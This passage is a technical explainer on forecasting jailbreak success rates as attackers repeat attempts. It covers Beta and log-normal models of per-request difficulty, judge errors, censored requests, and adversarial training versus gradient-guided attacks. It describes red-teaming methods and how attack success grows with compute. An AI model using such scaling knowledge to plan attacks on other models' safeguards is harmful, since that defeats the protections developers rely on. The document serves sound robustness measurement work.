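In their tests on jailbreaking, mathematics and programming, straight-line forecasts were inaccurate and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. This can happen because the line they describe treats the success rate itself as a power of N. Hughes and colleagues instead used −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), which always keeps ASR below 100%. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how accurate the 2024 formula is, although their objections about dependence and precision apply to it too.

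Kazdan and colleagues also tested an earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts requests into ranges of estimated p before fitting a distribution. It forecast better than the straight line but consistently underestimated success rates at large N. The method Kazdan and colleagues developed fits the distribution directly to the counts of successes and came closest to the measured rates across models and data sets.

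### The Beta model and the anchored forecast

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, published in January 2026, uses the same kind of fit in a method called SABER. It assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1)

When p is near zero, the second factor is close to 1, so the density behaves like p^(α−1). By the theorem above, α is the exponent of the attack curve at large N. The average p across requests is α/(α + β), so for a given α, a larger β means a single attempt succeeds less often.

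A computer finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. For K requests with n attempts each, where request i has k_i successes, it maximizes

ℓ(α, β) = Σ log B(k_i + α, n − k_i + β) − K log B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y) for positive x and y. The sum adds the log-probabilities of the counts over all requests, leaving out terms that don't depend on α or β.

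This gives a nonzero estimate of p for requests that have never broken, so the tester doesn't have to treat them as unbreakable or guess a probability. With an α of 0.37 and a β of 2.14, a request with no successes in 100 attempts has an expected p of 0.37/(0.37 + 2.14 + 100), or about 0.36%.

At large N, the Beta model makes the failure rate proportional to N^(−α). SABER's main forecast uses this to extend the curve from the last measured point:

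ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α

The method calls this an anchored forecast, because it starts from a measured success rate and needs only α from the fit.

Suppose that 100 attempts per request break 75% of requests, and the fit gives an α of 0.37. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the failure rate by 0.1^0.37, or 0.427. This lowers it from 25% to 10.7%, so the forecast ASR@1,000 is 89.3%. If the standard error of α is 0.04, which is realistic for 159 requests, the 95% range for the forecast is about 87% to 91%.

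The example closely follows a real test that attacked GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, with random text changes. SABER forecast a success rate of 89.4% from 100 attempts per request, and the measured rate was 92.6%, which is above the range just calculated. That range allows for error in α but not for error in ASR@100 or for a distribution that isn't exactly Beta, so intervals of this kind show only the minimum uncertainty.

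Because α is the slope of the failure rate, it can differ from an exponent fitted to −log(ASR). In the imaginary test set above, the failure rate has a steady slope of 0.30, while the slope of −log(ASR) is 0.42 between 10 and 100 attempts and 0.32 between 1,000 and 10,000.

### How accurate the forecasts are

SABER's tests covered three attacks, two target models and two judges, for 12 combinations. One attack made random changes to the text, and the other two used language models trained to attack other models. ADV-LLM writes text to add to a request, while Jailbreak-R1 reasons about how to rewrite the request. The targets were GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER forecast ASR@1,000 with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points.

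The comparison method estimated each p as k/n and had a mean error of 12.04 points. Both averages match the 12 individual results and the paper's abstract, but the introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, which does not.

The average error makes forecasting look easier than it is, because the measured success rate was above 98% in five of the 12 combinations, leaving little room for a forecast to be too high. Across the other seven, the mean error was 2.3 points for SABER and 17.2 for the comparison method. SABER's largest error was 6.1 points. Its forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, and underestimating the success rate is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

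The choice of judge changed the exponent considerably. For random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, α was 0.81 with a classifier released alongside HarmBench as the judge and 0.54 with GPT-4.1 mini. A difference this large between two training methods would look like strong evidence that one scales better, so testers should check that it persists under a second judge.

The researchers did not test the most robust models available at the time because of cost. The simple anchored forecast can be badly wrong for such models because it requires n to be much larger than β. For example, if a model has an α of 0.4 and a β of 1,000, attempts succeed 0.04% of the time on average. Under the Beta model, 100 attempts break 3.7% of requests and 1,000 attempts break 24%, but the anchored forecast from 100 attempts gives 62% for 1,000 attempts.

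SABER's correction for this situation adds β + (α − 1)/2 to both n and N in the formula, which brings the forecast in this example back to 24%. In the published tests, β was never above about 16, so the correction made little difference at 1,000 attempts, but it could be essential for the strongest current models. If no attempt succeeds on any request, even the corrected formula doesn't help, because the counts are consistent with a wide range of exponents.

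Another limit is that Kazdan and colleagues' method assumes independent attempts. They point out that it excludes attacks that learn from earlier attempts, such as those in which a second model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's answers. In such attacks, the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next, so a request no longer has a single p. Kazdan and colleagues also note that their tests stopped at 10,000 attempts, while large AI companies may need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more.

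### Dividing a limited number of attempts

A tester with a fixed total number of attempts must choose how many requests to divide them among. In a SABER simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. The 159 HarmBench requests used in these studies are too few for that division. On real data, the division mattered less. With 8,000 attempts in total, the mean forecast error was 2.1 to 2.3 points whether the tester used 40, 80 or 159 requests. With 800 attempts, it was 3.0 to 3.5 points.

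Kazdan and colleagues instead give more attempts to the hardest requests. Each new attempt goes to the request with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the one with the fewest attempts. Their analysis of a simpler estimator supports this approach. For that estimator, if the probabilities were known in advance, the best plan would give the most attempts to requests with p near 1/(2N), which is 0.05% for a forecast at 1,000 attempts.

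The strategy worked much better than an even split on artificial data with many easy requests and one very hard one. On the real data, the researchers couldn't separate its benefit from that of the improved fit.

The even split relies more heavily on the Beta assumption. Ten attempts provide a lot of information about requests with a p of 10% but almost none about requests with a p of 0.01%, so estimates for the latter depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. A statistical check found the Beta distribution acceptable in nine of SABER's 12 combinations, which is encouraging but not enough to support a claim about the exponent. A reasonable compromise is to start with an even split and then use the remaining attempts on requests that haven't broken. The likelihood formula still works, with a different n for each request.

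### Two attacks that change places

The tests on GPT-4.1 mini also show why a single attempt can't rank attacks reliably. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate at one attempt, but random text changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. The fitted values of α and β are 0.16 and 0.44 for ADV-LLM, and 0.37 and 2.14 for random text changes. Under the Beta model, they give these success rates:

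| Attempts | ADV-LLM | Random text changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 5 | 43% | 38% |
| 15 | 52% | 56% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |

The two curves cross at about nine attempts. The measured rates at 1,000 attempts were 75% and 93%, so the model's prediction is close for ADV-LLM and somewhat low for random text changes.

ADV-LLM does better at first because it nearly always works on many requests. But it hardly ever works on many others, and extra attempts on those achieve little. Random text changes rarely work on the first attempt, but fewer requests have a p close to zero, so repetition helps more. The attack with the smaller α gains less from more attempts. The paper states the opposite in one passage, but its formula and results support this reading.

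If two versions of a model had these two sets of probabilities under a single attack, their curves would cross as those of versions A and B do in the invented example.

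## Checking whether the curve has a fixed exponent

A fitted exponent describes a curve well only if the slope approaches a constant. Before comparing two exponents, researchers can use four checks on the recorded attempts to see whether it does.

### Plotting the local exponent

The local exponent is the slope over one short stretch of the curve. If the failure rate falls from F₁ at N₁ attempts to F₂ at N₂ attempts, it is

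log(F₁/F₂) / log(N₂/N₁)

A fall from 20% to 10% between 100 and 1,000 attempts gives 0.30. The first check is to calculate this for each stretch and plot the results against N. The shape of the plot depends on how common very small per-attempt success probabilities (p) are among the requests:

| Requests with very small p | Failure rate at large N | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Become rarer at a steady rate (power law) | Proportional to N^(−b) | Levels off at b |
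| Become rarer faster and faster (log-normal) | No fixed power of N | Keeps rising, roughly with log N |
| Don't exist below some minimum p | Proportional to N^(−ν)e^(−μN) | Rises in proportion to N |
| Include some with a p of exactly zero | Levels off above zero | Falls to zero |

Some drift in the local exponent is harmless. Even if −log(ASR) follows an exact power law with exponent b, the local exponent of the failure rate starts below b and rises toward it as ASR approaches 100%. The Beta model from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models* behaves similarly, with α as the limit. Drift is a warning sign when the local exponent rises past the fitted limit and keeps rising.

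Biroli found this pattern in September 2026, using 400 requests from AdvBench, another public collection, and 10,000 attempts per request. The attack added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's words inside the model, so it needs access to the model's weights. On Qwen2.5-3B, the local exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 in the hundreds. The results for the 7-billion-parameter version are less dramatic but more reliable, for reasons explained below:

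| Attempts | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, Granite Guardian as judge | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Measured, HarmBench classifier as judge | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Log-normal fit to the HarmBench results | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts predicts local exponents between 0.13 and 0.28 over this range. The measured values rise above 0.28 under both judges and show no sign of leveling off.

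Biroli's explanation is that difficulty has a log-normal spread, meaning that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. Suppose that the median p is 1% and that one standard deviation is a factor of ten. Then 50% of requests have a p below 1%, 15.9% have a p below 0.1%, 2.3% below 0.01%, and 0.13% below 0.001%. Because the survivors of N attempts are mostly requests with a p below about 1/N, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts their number by a larger factor than the one before: about 3, then 7, then 17. In general, at large N,

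local exponent ≈ (log N − m) / s²

where m is the mean of −log p across requests and s is its standard deviation. The exponent rises steadily with log N, and it rises more slowly if the requests differ more in difficulty.

This has an awkward consequence for comparing training methods. Under a power law, dividing every p by ten moves the curve without changing its exponent. Under a log-normal spread, the same change lowers the local exponent at every budget. For the imaginary test set above, the approximate values are:

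| Range of attempts | Original version | Every p divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 1.23 | 0.84 |

A tester who measured both versions between 100 and 1,000 attempts would conclude that the second had less than half the exponent, even though training only made every request ten times harder to break. Comparing the slopes at equal failure rates avoids this mistake. Both versions have an exponent of 0.50 as their failure rates fall from 50% to 16%, but the second takes ten times as many attempts to reach each rate. If training had instead changed the curve's shape by doubling the standard deviation, the same fall would take a hundredfold increase in attempts, and the exponent would be 0.25.

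The log-normal law also gave more accurate forecasts than its rivals. Biroli fitted each one to results from 100 noise variations per request and compared its forecasts with the measured failure rates at up to 10,000 variations. Across two models and three ways of combining the judges, the log-normal forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.05 to 1.23, compared with 1.3 to 1.9 for the Beta model and 1.4 to 20 for a power law. However, the log-normal fit used 300 answers from each of its 100 variations, or 30,000 answers per request. That is three times as many as in the run it was forecasting, so the result is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for forecasting as a way to save compute.

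The models in these tests were also all released before 2025. A smaller test with random changes to the text, as in the original Best-of-N attack, gave the same log-normal shape, but its spread depended on the type and strength of the changes. With noise on Qwen2.5-3B, the standard deviation fell from 1.60 at the weakest setting to 0.55 at the strongest. Changing the attack's strength can therefore change the local exponent of the same model.

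Short runs on hard targets can't distinguish these shapes. When Biroli repeated the test with 200 HarmBench requests and required both judges to agree, none of the 1,950 attempts succeeded on 135 of the requests. Every method forecast the failure rate to within about 10% in this test. This check therefore needs the most attempts on the best-defended models.

### When the hardest request takes over

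The second check is for a change that any finite test set eventually produces. One request in the set has the smallest p. After enough attempts, nearly all of the remaining failure rate comes from that request, and for a set of P requests it is about

(1 − p_min)^N / P

This curve is exponential, regardless of how difficulty is distributed in a larger population. The local exponent becomes roughly N × p_min, where N is the number of attempts and p_min is the chance that a single attempt succeeds on the hardest request. If p_min is 1%, the exponent is about 1 at 100 attempts and 10 at 1,000.

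To find where this begins, testers can calculate each request's share of the remaining failure rate at each N. Once a single request contributes more than half, the slope mostly describes that request. On Qwen2.5-7B, no request reached that share within 5,000 attempts, so the table of its local exponents is trustworthy. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the hardest request had a p of about 1 in 111 under the Granite judge. The exponents above 2 at N in the hundreds are therefore partly due to the test set, and at larger N the local exponent rose to about 100.

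Halder and colleagues give a different reason for an exponential turn. They consider the chance that an answer is safe, which is 1 − p, and suppose that its highest value across all requests is e^(−μ). They also suppose that the share of requests within a small fraction ε of that maximum is proportional to ε^ν. A request at a distance ε from the maximum survives k attempts with probability

[e^(−μ)(1 − ε)]^k ≈ e^(−μk)e^(−εk)

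The first factor is the same for every request. Averaging the second over requests gives a power law, by the same calculation as in the theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues, so the failure rate is proportional to

k^(−ν)e^(−μk)

If μ is zero, some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, and only the power law remains. If μ is positive, even the hardest request has some minimum chance of getting an unsafe answer, and the exponential eventually dominates. Halder and colleagues interpret μ as the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. In their theory, a weak attack makes unsafe answers slightly more likely but leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong attack leaves no requests that safe.

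Their experiments added adversarial text to the prompt. The curve under attack stayed close to a power law for a model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, but bent clearly downward for the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B.

Biroli's account predicts the same contrast. A stronger attack raises the p of every request, including the hardest one in the test set, so the curve turns exponential at a smaller budget. Against a well-defended model, the turn may come beyond the largest budget tested. Varying the strength of the attack or of the model's defenses therefore can't settle the dispute.

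Varying the number of requests could help show whether the turn in the curve comes from the test set or from the attack. If it comes from the test set, it should move to larger budgets as the set grows, because a larger sample usually contains a harder request. With the imaginary log-normal spread above, the hardest of 100 requests typically has a p of about 1 in 30,000, and the hardest of 10,000 about 1 in 700,000, so the turn would come after about 20 times as many attempts in the larger set. If the attack instead gives every request a minimum p of, say, 0.01%, the turn should stay near 10,000 attempts once the set is large enough to include requests close to that minimum.

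Testers can vary the size of the test set without writing new requests by drawing random subsets of those they have. Biroli drew 300 subsets of each size, and the turn moved to larger N as the subsets grew. This supports the finite-test-set explanation for attacks that add random noise. But Biroli didn't test the optimized injections that Halder and colleagues used, and says that the model doesn't cover attacks that improve a prompt step by step. A strong injection might create a real minimum, and running the same subset test on injection data would show whether it does.

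### Requests that never break

The third check concerns requests that are still unbroken when the test ends. Statisticians call these observations censored because the tester knows that breaking each request takes more attempts than the test allowed, but not how many more. Similarly, researchers know only a minimum survival time for patients who are alive when a medical trial ends.

Leaving these requests out makes a model look weaker than it is. Biroli compared two fits for Llama 3.1 8B, one to all 100 requests and one to only the 80 that had broken often enough to be fitted individually. Dropping the other 20 doubled the typical p, from about 6% to 13%. It also reduced the standard deviation of log p from 1.89 to 1.36, which by the formula above makes the local exponent rise almost twice as fast. If one training method leaves more requests unbroken than another, dropping them would distort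 the better method's curve more.

The solution is to keep every request in the likelihood, as the Beta fit described earlier does. On Qwen2.5-7B with the HarmBench judge, doing so reduced the average error in the forecast failure rate from a factor of 1.49 to 1.07.

Some requests might instead have a p of exactly zero, which would put a ceiling on the success rate like the one in the saturating curves described earlier. To test for this, a tester adds one more parameter, z, for the share of requests that can't be broken:

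ASR@N = (1 − z) × ASR@N of the breakable requests

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve of this kind to attacks on open models protected by an instruction to assess each request before answering it. They used a Beta distribution for the breakable requests. After 100 attempts, the attack had broken 67% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 22% on Qwen2.5-7B and 15% on Gemma 2 9B, but the fitted curve gave 55%, 19% and 9%. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%, all below what the attack had already achieved with 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about larger budgets. They attribute the poor fit to the single Beta distribution, which couldn't represent both the requests that broke on nearly every attempt and the many others that rarely broke.

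A flat stretch in a short run is weak evidence that the remaining requests have a p of zero. If requests have a p of 0.01%, 99% of them survive 100 attempts, but only 37% survive 10,000. If n attempts on a request all fail, that rules out only values of p above about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 3% after 100 attempts and 0.03% after 10,000. Biroli's log-normal law assumes no request has a p of zero, yet it forecast well even when up to 43 of the 400 requests survived all 10,000 attempts, so those requests may just have had a very low p.

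A curve can also flatten because the attempts repeat one another. Zhang and colleagues found this fault in an early version of their test. They had used the same prompt each time and set the target to choose its most probable next token at every step, so all 100 attempts were the same. Each answer looked normal when read alone. They now divide the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts, N. After they fixed the fault, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests. A low ratio doesn't always indicate a fault, because a safeguard that returns a standard refusal also produces identical answers.

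Requests that never broke also make a common way of calculating a curve's margin of error unreliable. In a bootstrap, the tester draws many artificial data sets from the real one and sees how much the result varies. If the tester redraws each request's successes using its measured success rate, a request that broke once may show no successes, but one that never broke will always show none because its measured rate is zero. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 requests with a p of 1% and 100 attempts each, for which the true ASR@100 is 63.4%. The bootstrap's nominal 95% intervals contained that value in only 4% of the simulated tests. When an attack breaks nothing, this method gives an interval from 0% to 0%, whereas an exact calculation for 0 successes in 100 requests gives an upper limit of 3.6%. Bootstrap intervals of this kind are therefore a poor basis for claiming that two exponents differ.

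### False alarms from the judge

The fourth check is to measure how often the judge wrongly classifies a safe answer as harmful. Suppose it does so at a constant rate f for every answer. An attempt then counts as a failure only if the answer is safe and the judge recognizes it as safe, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − f). Over N attempts,

measured failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − f)^N

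The table applies this to an imaginary model whose true failure rate halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, for an exponent of 0.30.

| Attempts | True failure rate | Measured, f = 0.01% | Measured, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 20% | 19.8% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.0% | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 1.8% | 0.0002% |

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the measured exponent is 0.34 between 10 and 100 attempts, 0.69 between 100 and 1,000, and 4.2 between 1,000 and 10,000. With a rate of 0.01%, the exponent between 100 and 1,000 attempts is only 0.34. Two training methods with identical true curves could therefore appear to have exponents of 0.69 and 0.34 over that range if the judge's false-alarm rate were ten times higher on one method's answers. At either rate, the judge would look almost perfect in a test with one attempt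 per request.

For small f, (1 − f)^N is nearly e^(−fN), so the measured curve has the form Halder and colleagues derived, with the false-alarm rate in place of μ. In the subset test above, an exponential turn that stays at the same budget as the test set grows could therefore come from a strong attack or from a judge with a constant error rate. Halder and colleagues used the language model Mistral-7B as their judge, and a small rate of false alarms would have added to the μ they measured.

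Missed harmful answers have a milder effect. If the judge misses the same share of them on every request, it divides every p by the same constant. This shifts the curve to the right but does not change a power law's exponent at large N.

Biroli shows that judge errors can be large. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers as harmful, while the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3% of the same answers. A blind human review of 500 answers from the longer run confirmed only 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. But HarmBench, the stricter judge, caught only 30% of the harmful answers that at least one of the two had flagged, compared with 85% for Granite.

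Both judges also missed harmful answers. In a sample of 96 answers that neither had flagged, three were harmful. About 3.8 million of the 4 million answers in that run went unflagged by both judges. If the sample is representative, about 120,000 of these were harmful, roughly four times as many as the two judges together correctly flagged. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three harmful answers.

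False alarms were most serious on the hardest requests. Reviewers checked 97 answers that only Granite had flagged on the 20 hardest requests and found just two harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers to those requests, so the "p" of the hardest request was mostly the judge's error rate. The exponential turn after about 111 attempts on this model is therefore partly an artifact of the judge. With HarmBench as the judge, the local exponent still drifted upward but no exponential turn appeared within 10,000 attempts, so the evidence for the drift is stronger than the evidence for the turn.

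Biroli also tried adding a constant f to the fit. The best value for Granite on this model was about 0.3%, and including it barely changed the fitted mean and spread. But the review showed that the error rate varied from request to request, so a single constant can't correct the curve.

Disagreements between judges can grow with repeated sampling. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one answer per request, the success rate was 0% according to all three judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% according to a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model following written criteria. An informal manual review put the rate at about 42%. Some answers counted as successes were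 incoherent text containing words from the request.

Judge errors can also differ between defenses, and the effect can be large after many attempts. Zhang and colleagues rescored the same stored answers with a second judge, a classifier that responds to harmful intent as well as harmful content. For Gemma 2 9B with no defense, the success rate after 100 attempts was 62% under their main judge and 70% under the classifier. With a defense that rephrases each request, it was 41% under the main judge and 99% under the classifier. The classifier's scores made the model look easier to break with the defense than without it, because the rephrasing led to answers that restated the harmful request and the classifier counted the restatement as harm.

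An audit for comparing exponents should therefore sample flagged answers separately for each training method, with extra samples from the hardest requests, where a few false alarms distort the exponent most. A random sample of flags would mostly cover easy requests, which break early and have little influence on the slope at large N. The sample also has to be large enough for the number of attempts. By the same 3/n rule, showing that f is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 safe answers with no false alarms, and at 10,000 attempts even a rate of 0.01% would more than double the exponent in the table.

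## Measuring optimization steps against adversarial training

The formulas for repeated sampling don't apply to an attack that optimizes a prompt, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Howe and colleagues used such an attack to both train and test models, so their data show how fast the attacker's compute has to grow as the defender's grows.

### Steps that build on one another

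A gradient-guided attack uses the target's weights to adjust a short string of tokens added to the request. At each step it calculates a loss, a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. The gradient roughly estimates how much each possible token swap would lower the loss. The attack tries a set of promising swaps, keeps the best one, and starts the next step from there.

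For a single request, let h_t be the chance that step t succeeds if all earlier steps have failed. The chance that the request survives T steps is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) ⋯ (1 − h_T)

In repeated sampling, every h equals the per-attempt success probability p, and the product becomes (1 − p)^T. In a gradient-guided attack, h is typically near zero at first, rises as the string improves, and returns to zero if the search gets stuck. Because the attack has no fixed p to average over requests, the theorem that relates the exponent to the density of p near zero doesn't apply.

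Short runs are also a poorer guide to long ones when the budget is measured in optimization steps rather than independent attempts. With independent attempts, half the budget achieves at least half of the full budget's expected success rate. That doesn't hold for steps. If every request takes exactly 40 steps to break, ASR is 0% after 39 steps and 100% after 40. Testers also can't shuffle the steps to simulate new runs, as Hughes and colleagues did with attempts, because the string at step 40 depends on the 39 steps before it. The whole run is a single observation, and testers should record the step at which each request first broke.

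### Attack curves for classifiers

Howe and colleagues tested ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned most of these models into classifiers for six tasks: detecting spam, judging whether a movie review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. An attack succeeds if it makes the model mislabel an input it had previously labeled correctly. Measuring success this way requires no judge, so a judge's false positives can't distort the curve. But flipping a label is much easier than eliciting a long harmful answer, so the numbers don't apply to jailbreaks.

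Both model families date from before 2025, so the results are historical. The newer ten-step tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues are too short to update the slopes.

Besides the gradient-guided attack, the researchers used a beam search and a random attack. The beam search builds the added string one token at a time while keeping several candidates. The random attack draws a new string at every step, so its steps are independent attempts, whereas steps in the other two attacks build on earlier ones. The study used both kinds of attack on the same models.

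They plotted the logit of ASR, which is the logarithm of the odds of success, against the logarithm of attack compute C. The points lay close enough to straight lines for them to fit a slope s to each model:

log[ASR/(1 − ASR)] = s log C + constant

When ASR is low, it grows in proportion to C^s. When ASR is high, the failure rate falls in proportion to C^(−s), so s matches the exponent b in the earlier formulas. A smaller s is better for the defender.

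The line can also be interpreted without p. Each input takes a certain amount of compute to break, and s describes how widely those amounts vary. Going from 25% to 75% success multiplies the odds by nine, which takes 9^(1/s) times as much compute. That is a factor of about 5 for a slope of 1.4 and about 59,000 for a slope of 0.2. As in repeated sampling, the slope would not change if every input took ten times as much compute to break.

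On the spam task, the slopes for the Pythia models were roughly 1.0 to 1.8 under the gradient attack and 0.15 to 0.30 under the random attack. A hundredfold increase in compute raises the attack success rate from 1% to 86% at a slope of 1.4, but only to 2.5% at a slope of 0.2. None of these classifiers had been adversarially trained, so the flat curves came entirely from the weakness of the random attack.

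The gradient slopes also suggest that the steps build on one another. When ASR is low, doubling the number of independent attempts can at most double ASR, but at a slope of 1.4, doubling the number of steps increases it 2.6-fold. The evidence isn't conclusive because the fits also include high success rates, where even independent attempts can produce logit slopes above 1.

### Slopes by model size

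Howe and colleagues conclude that larger models often have smaller slopes. The table gives the change in s for each tenfold increase in model size. The number in brackets is R², the share of the variation in slope that a straight-line trend with size accounts for.

| Task | Pythia, gradient | Pythia, beam search | Qwen2.5, gradient | Qwen2.5, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | −0.42 (0.78) | – | – | – |
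| Helpfulness | −0.33 (0.80) | – | – | – |
| Harmlessness | −0.24 (0.18) | −0.09 (0.06) | +0.11 (0.04) | −0.24 (0.47) |
| Spam | −0.08 (0.09) | +0.14 (0.25) | −0.46 (0.33) | +0.25 (0.32) |
| Password match | −0.02 (0.00) | – | – | – |
| Word length | +0.07 (0.02) | – | – | – |

The slope clearly declines with model size for movie reviews and helpfulness. For movie reviews, the fitted slope falls by about 1.3 across the full range of Pythia sizes. On the other tasks, size explains little. For Qwen2.5, the direction of the trend depends on the attack. Larger spam classifiers had smaller slopes under the gradient attack and larger ones under beam search, while the harmlessness task showed the opposite. Those fits use only four or five model sizes, and the researchers warn that they can be deceiving.

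Measuring attack compute as a share of pretraining compute doesn't affect these slopes, because it moves a model's whole line sideways without tilting it.

### What adversarial training changed

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacked inputs to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. They gradually raised the number of attack steps from round to round. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed constant or improved, and enough rounds brought the attack success rate below 5% at every model size.

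After adversarial training, attack success still rose smoothly with compute, but from a lower level. On the spam task, a small amount of training cut the success rate of an attack using a millionth of pretraining compute from 50% to less than 10%. Howe and colleagues describe this as better scaling, but a lower success rate at one budget could come from a lower line or from a flatter one. The drop cuts the odds of success by a factor of at least nine. If the slope s stayed at 1.4, the attacker could offset a ninefold cut with about five times as much compute. The slopes in the table all come from models without adversarial training, so they don't show whether training reduced s.

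### Attacker growth against defender growth

Howe and colleagues found the attack compute needed to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted attack compute against training compute on logarithmic axes, where a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training compute forces the attacker to double theirs. The slopes were below 1 at every model size in the main comparison, so the attacker needed less than twice the compute to maintain the 2% success rate when training compute doubled.

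The attack exponent helps determine this slope. Suppose that the logarithm of the odds of success rises by s log A, where A is attack compute, and falls by d log D, where D is the compute spent on adversarial training:

log odds = s log A − d log D + constant

Keeping the odds fixed requires

A ∝ D^(d/s)

The defender falls behind when d is smaller than s. For example, with invented values of 1.4 for s and 0.7 for d, the compute an attacker needs to maintain the same success rate grows as the square root of the defender's compute. If the defender uses a hundred times as much training compute, the attacker needs only ten times as much attack compute. If both sides instead double their compute ten times, an attack success rate of 2% rises to 72%.

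A training method with the same d but an s of 0.7 would let the defender keep pace. A smaller attack exponent therefore slows the attacker on a finished model and also makes further training more worthwhile. This simple version assumes that s stays constant throughout training. If training also reduces s, each doubling helps the defender more than the one before.

The test sets in the published comparison had 500 inputs, so a 2% success rate means the attack worked on about ten of them. The slope also doesn't show which side uses more compute in total. Training a model takes far more compute than attacking one input, but the developer trains the model once, while the attacker needs more compute for each new input. The slope was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

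Larger models had lines that sat higher and further to the left, so adversarial training with the same share of pretraining compute forced the attacker to use a larger share. Increasing model size could therefore eventually favor the defender, even if the slope stays below 1 for every individual model. For example, doubling the training share on one model might raise the attacker's share 1.4-fold, while doing so and also moving to a larger model might raise it threefold. Howe and colleagues say that defense would gain the advantage in the long run if the trend continued.

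Much of the benefit of size seems to come from greater robustness before adversarial training begins. Larger models that started with this advantage kept it, but training didn't widen it. They also needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round used so much more compute that the total was higher. The largest model in the main comparison had 6.7 billion parameters, so the projected advantage for defenders depends on extrapolating far beyond that size.

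### The cost of holding attacks below 10%

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used the public data from these experiments to measure how the resources needed for defense grow with model size. Canale preregistered the analysis, publishing the plan and the decision rule before examining the outcomes. The analysis covers Pythia models of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each attacked with 128 gradient-guided steps per input.

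The compute total includes all adversarial training, along with the search for attacks, until the success rate falls to 10% or less and stays there at the next evaluation. Accuracy on clean inputs must also stay within two percentage points of its starting value. Because the models were evaluated only every few rounds, each total is known only to lie within a range. Canale fitted a power law to the ranges instead of treating their endpoints as exact measurements.

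On the spam task, the compute needed for adversarial training grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. All 16 training runs reached the target. The largest model was about 350 times the size of the smallest but needed only about 33 times as much compute. Adversarial training used about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

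Those shares are 30 to 300 times the 0.001% that Howe and colleagues give for the training that cut the spam success rate from 50% to under 10%. They may have meant a fraction of 0.001, or 0.1%, which would fall within Canale's range.

The exponent was below 1 on the other tasks too:

| Task | Exponent of training cost with model size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
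| Password match | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Movie reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |

This result is consistent with the finding that attackers outpace defenders, because the two describe different changes. In the earlier comparison, the model stays the same while both sides use more compute. Canale fixes the number of attack steps and varies the size of the model. Each attack step takes more compute on a larger model, roughly in proportion to its size, while the compute needed for training rises more slowly. On any one of those models, the attacker can still offset a doubling of training compute with less than a doubling of attack compute.

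An exponent of 0.60 therefore describes how the defender's compute grows with model size. It is not an attack exponent, and the attack curve could be steep or flat.

The estimate may also be too low. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for only five, and the attack gained strength more slowly on the small models. Canale notes that this plausibly inflated the small models' compute figures, which would flatten the trend. The four smallest models shared a schedule, but the exponent for those alone is 0.25, with an interval of −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether this happened. The exponent also varied with the test attack, from 0.50 with 32 or 64 steps to 0.60 with 128.

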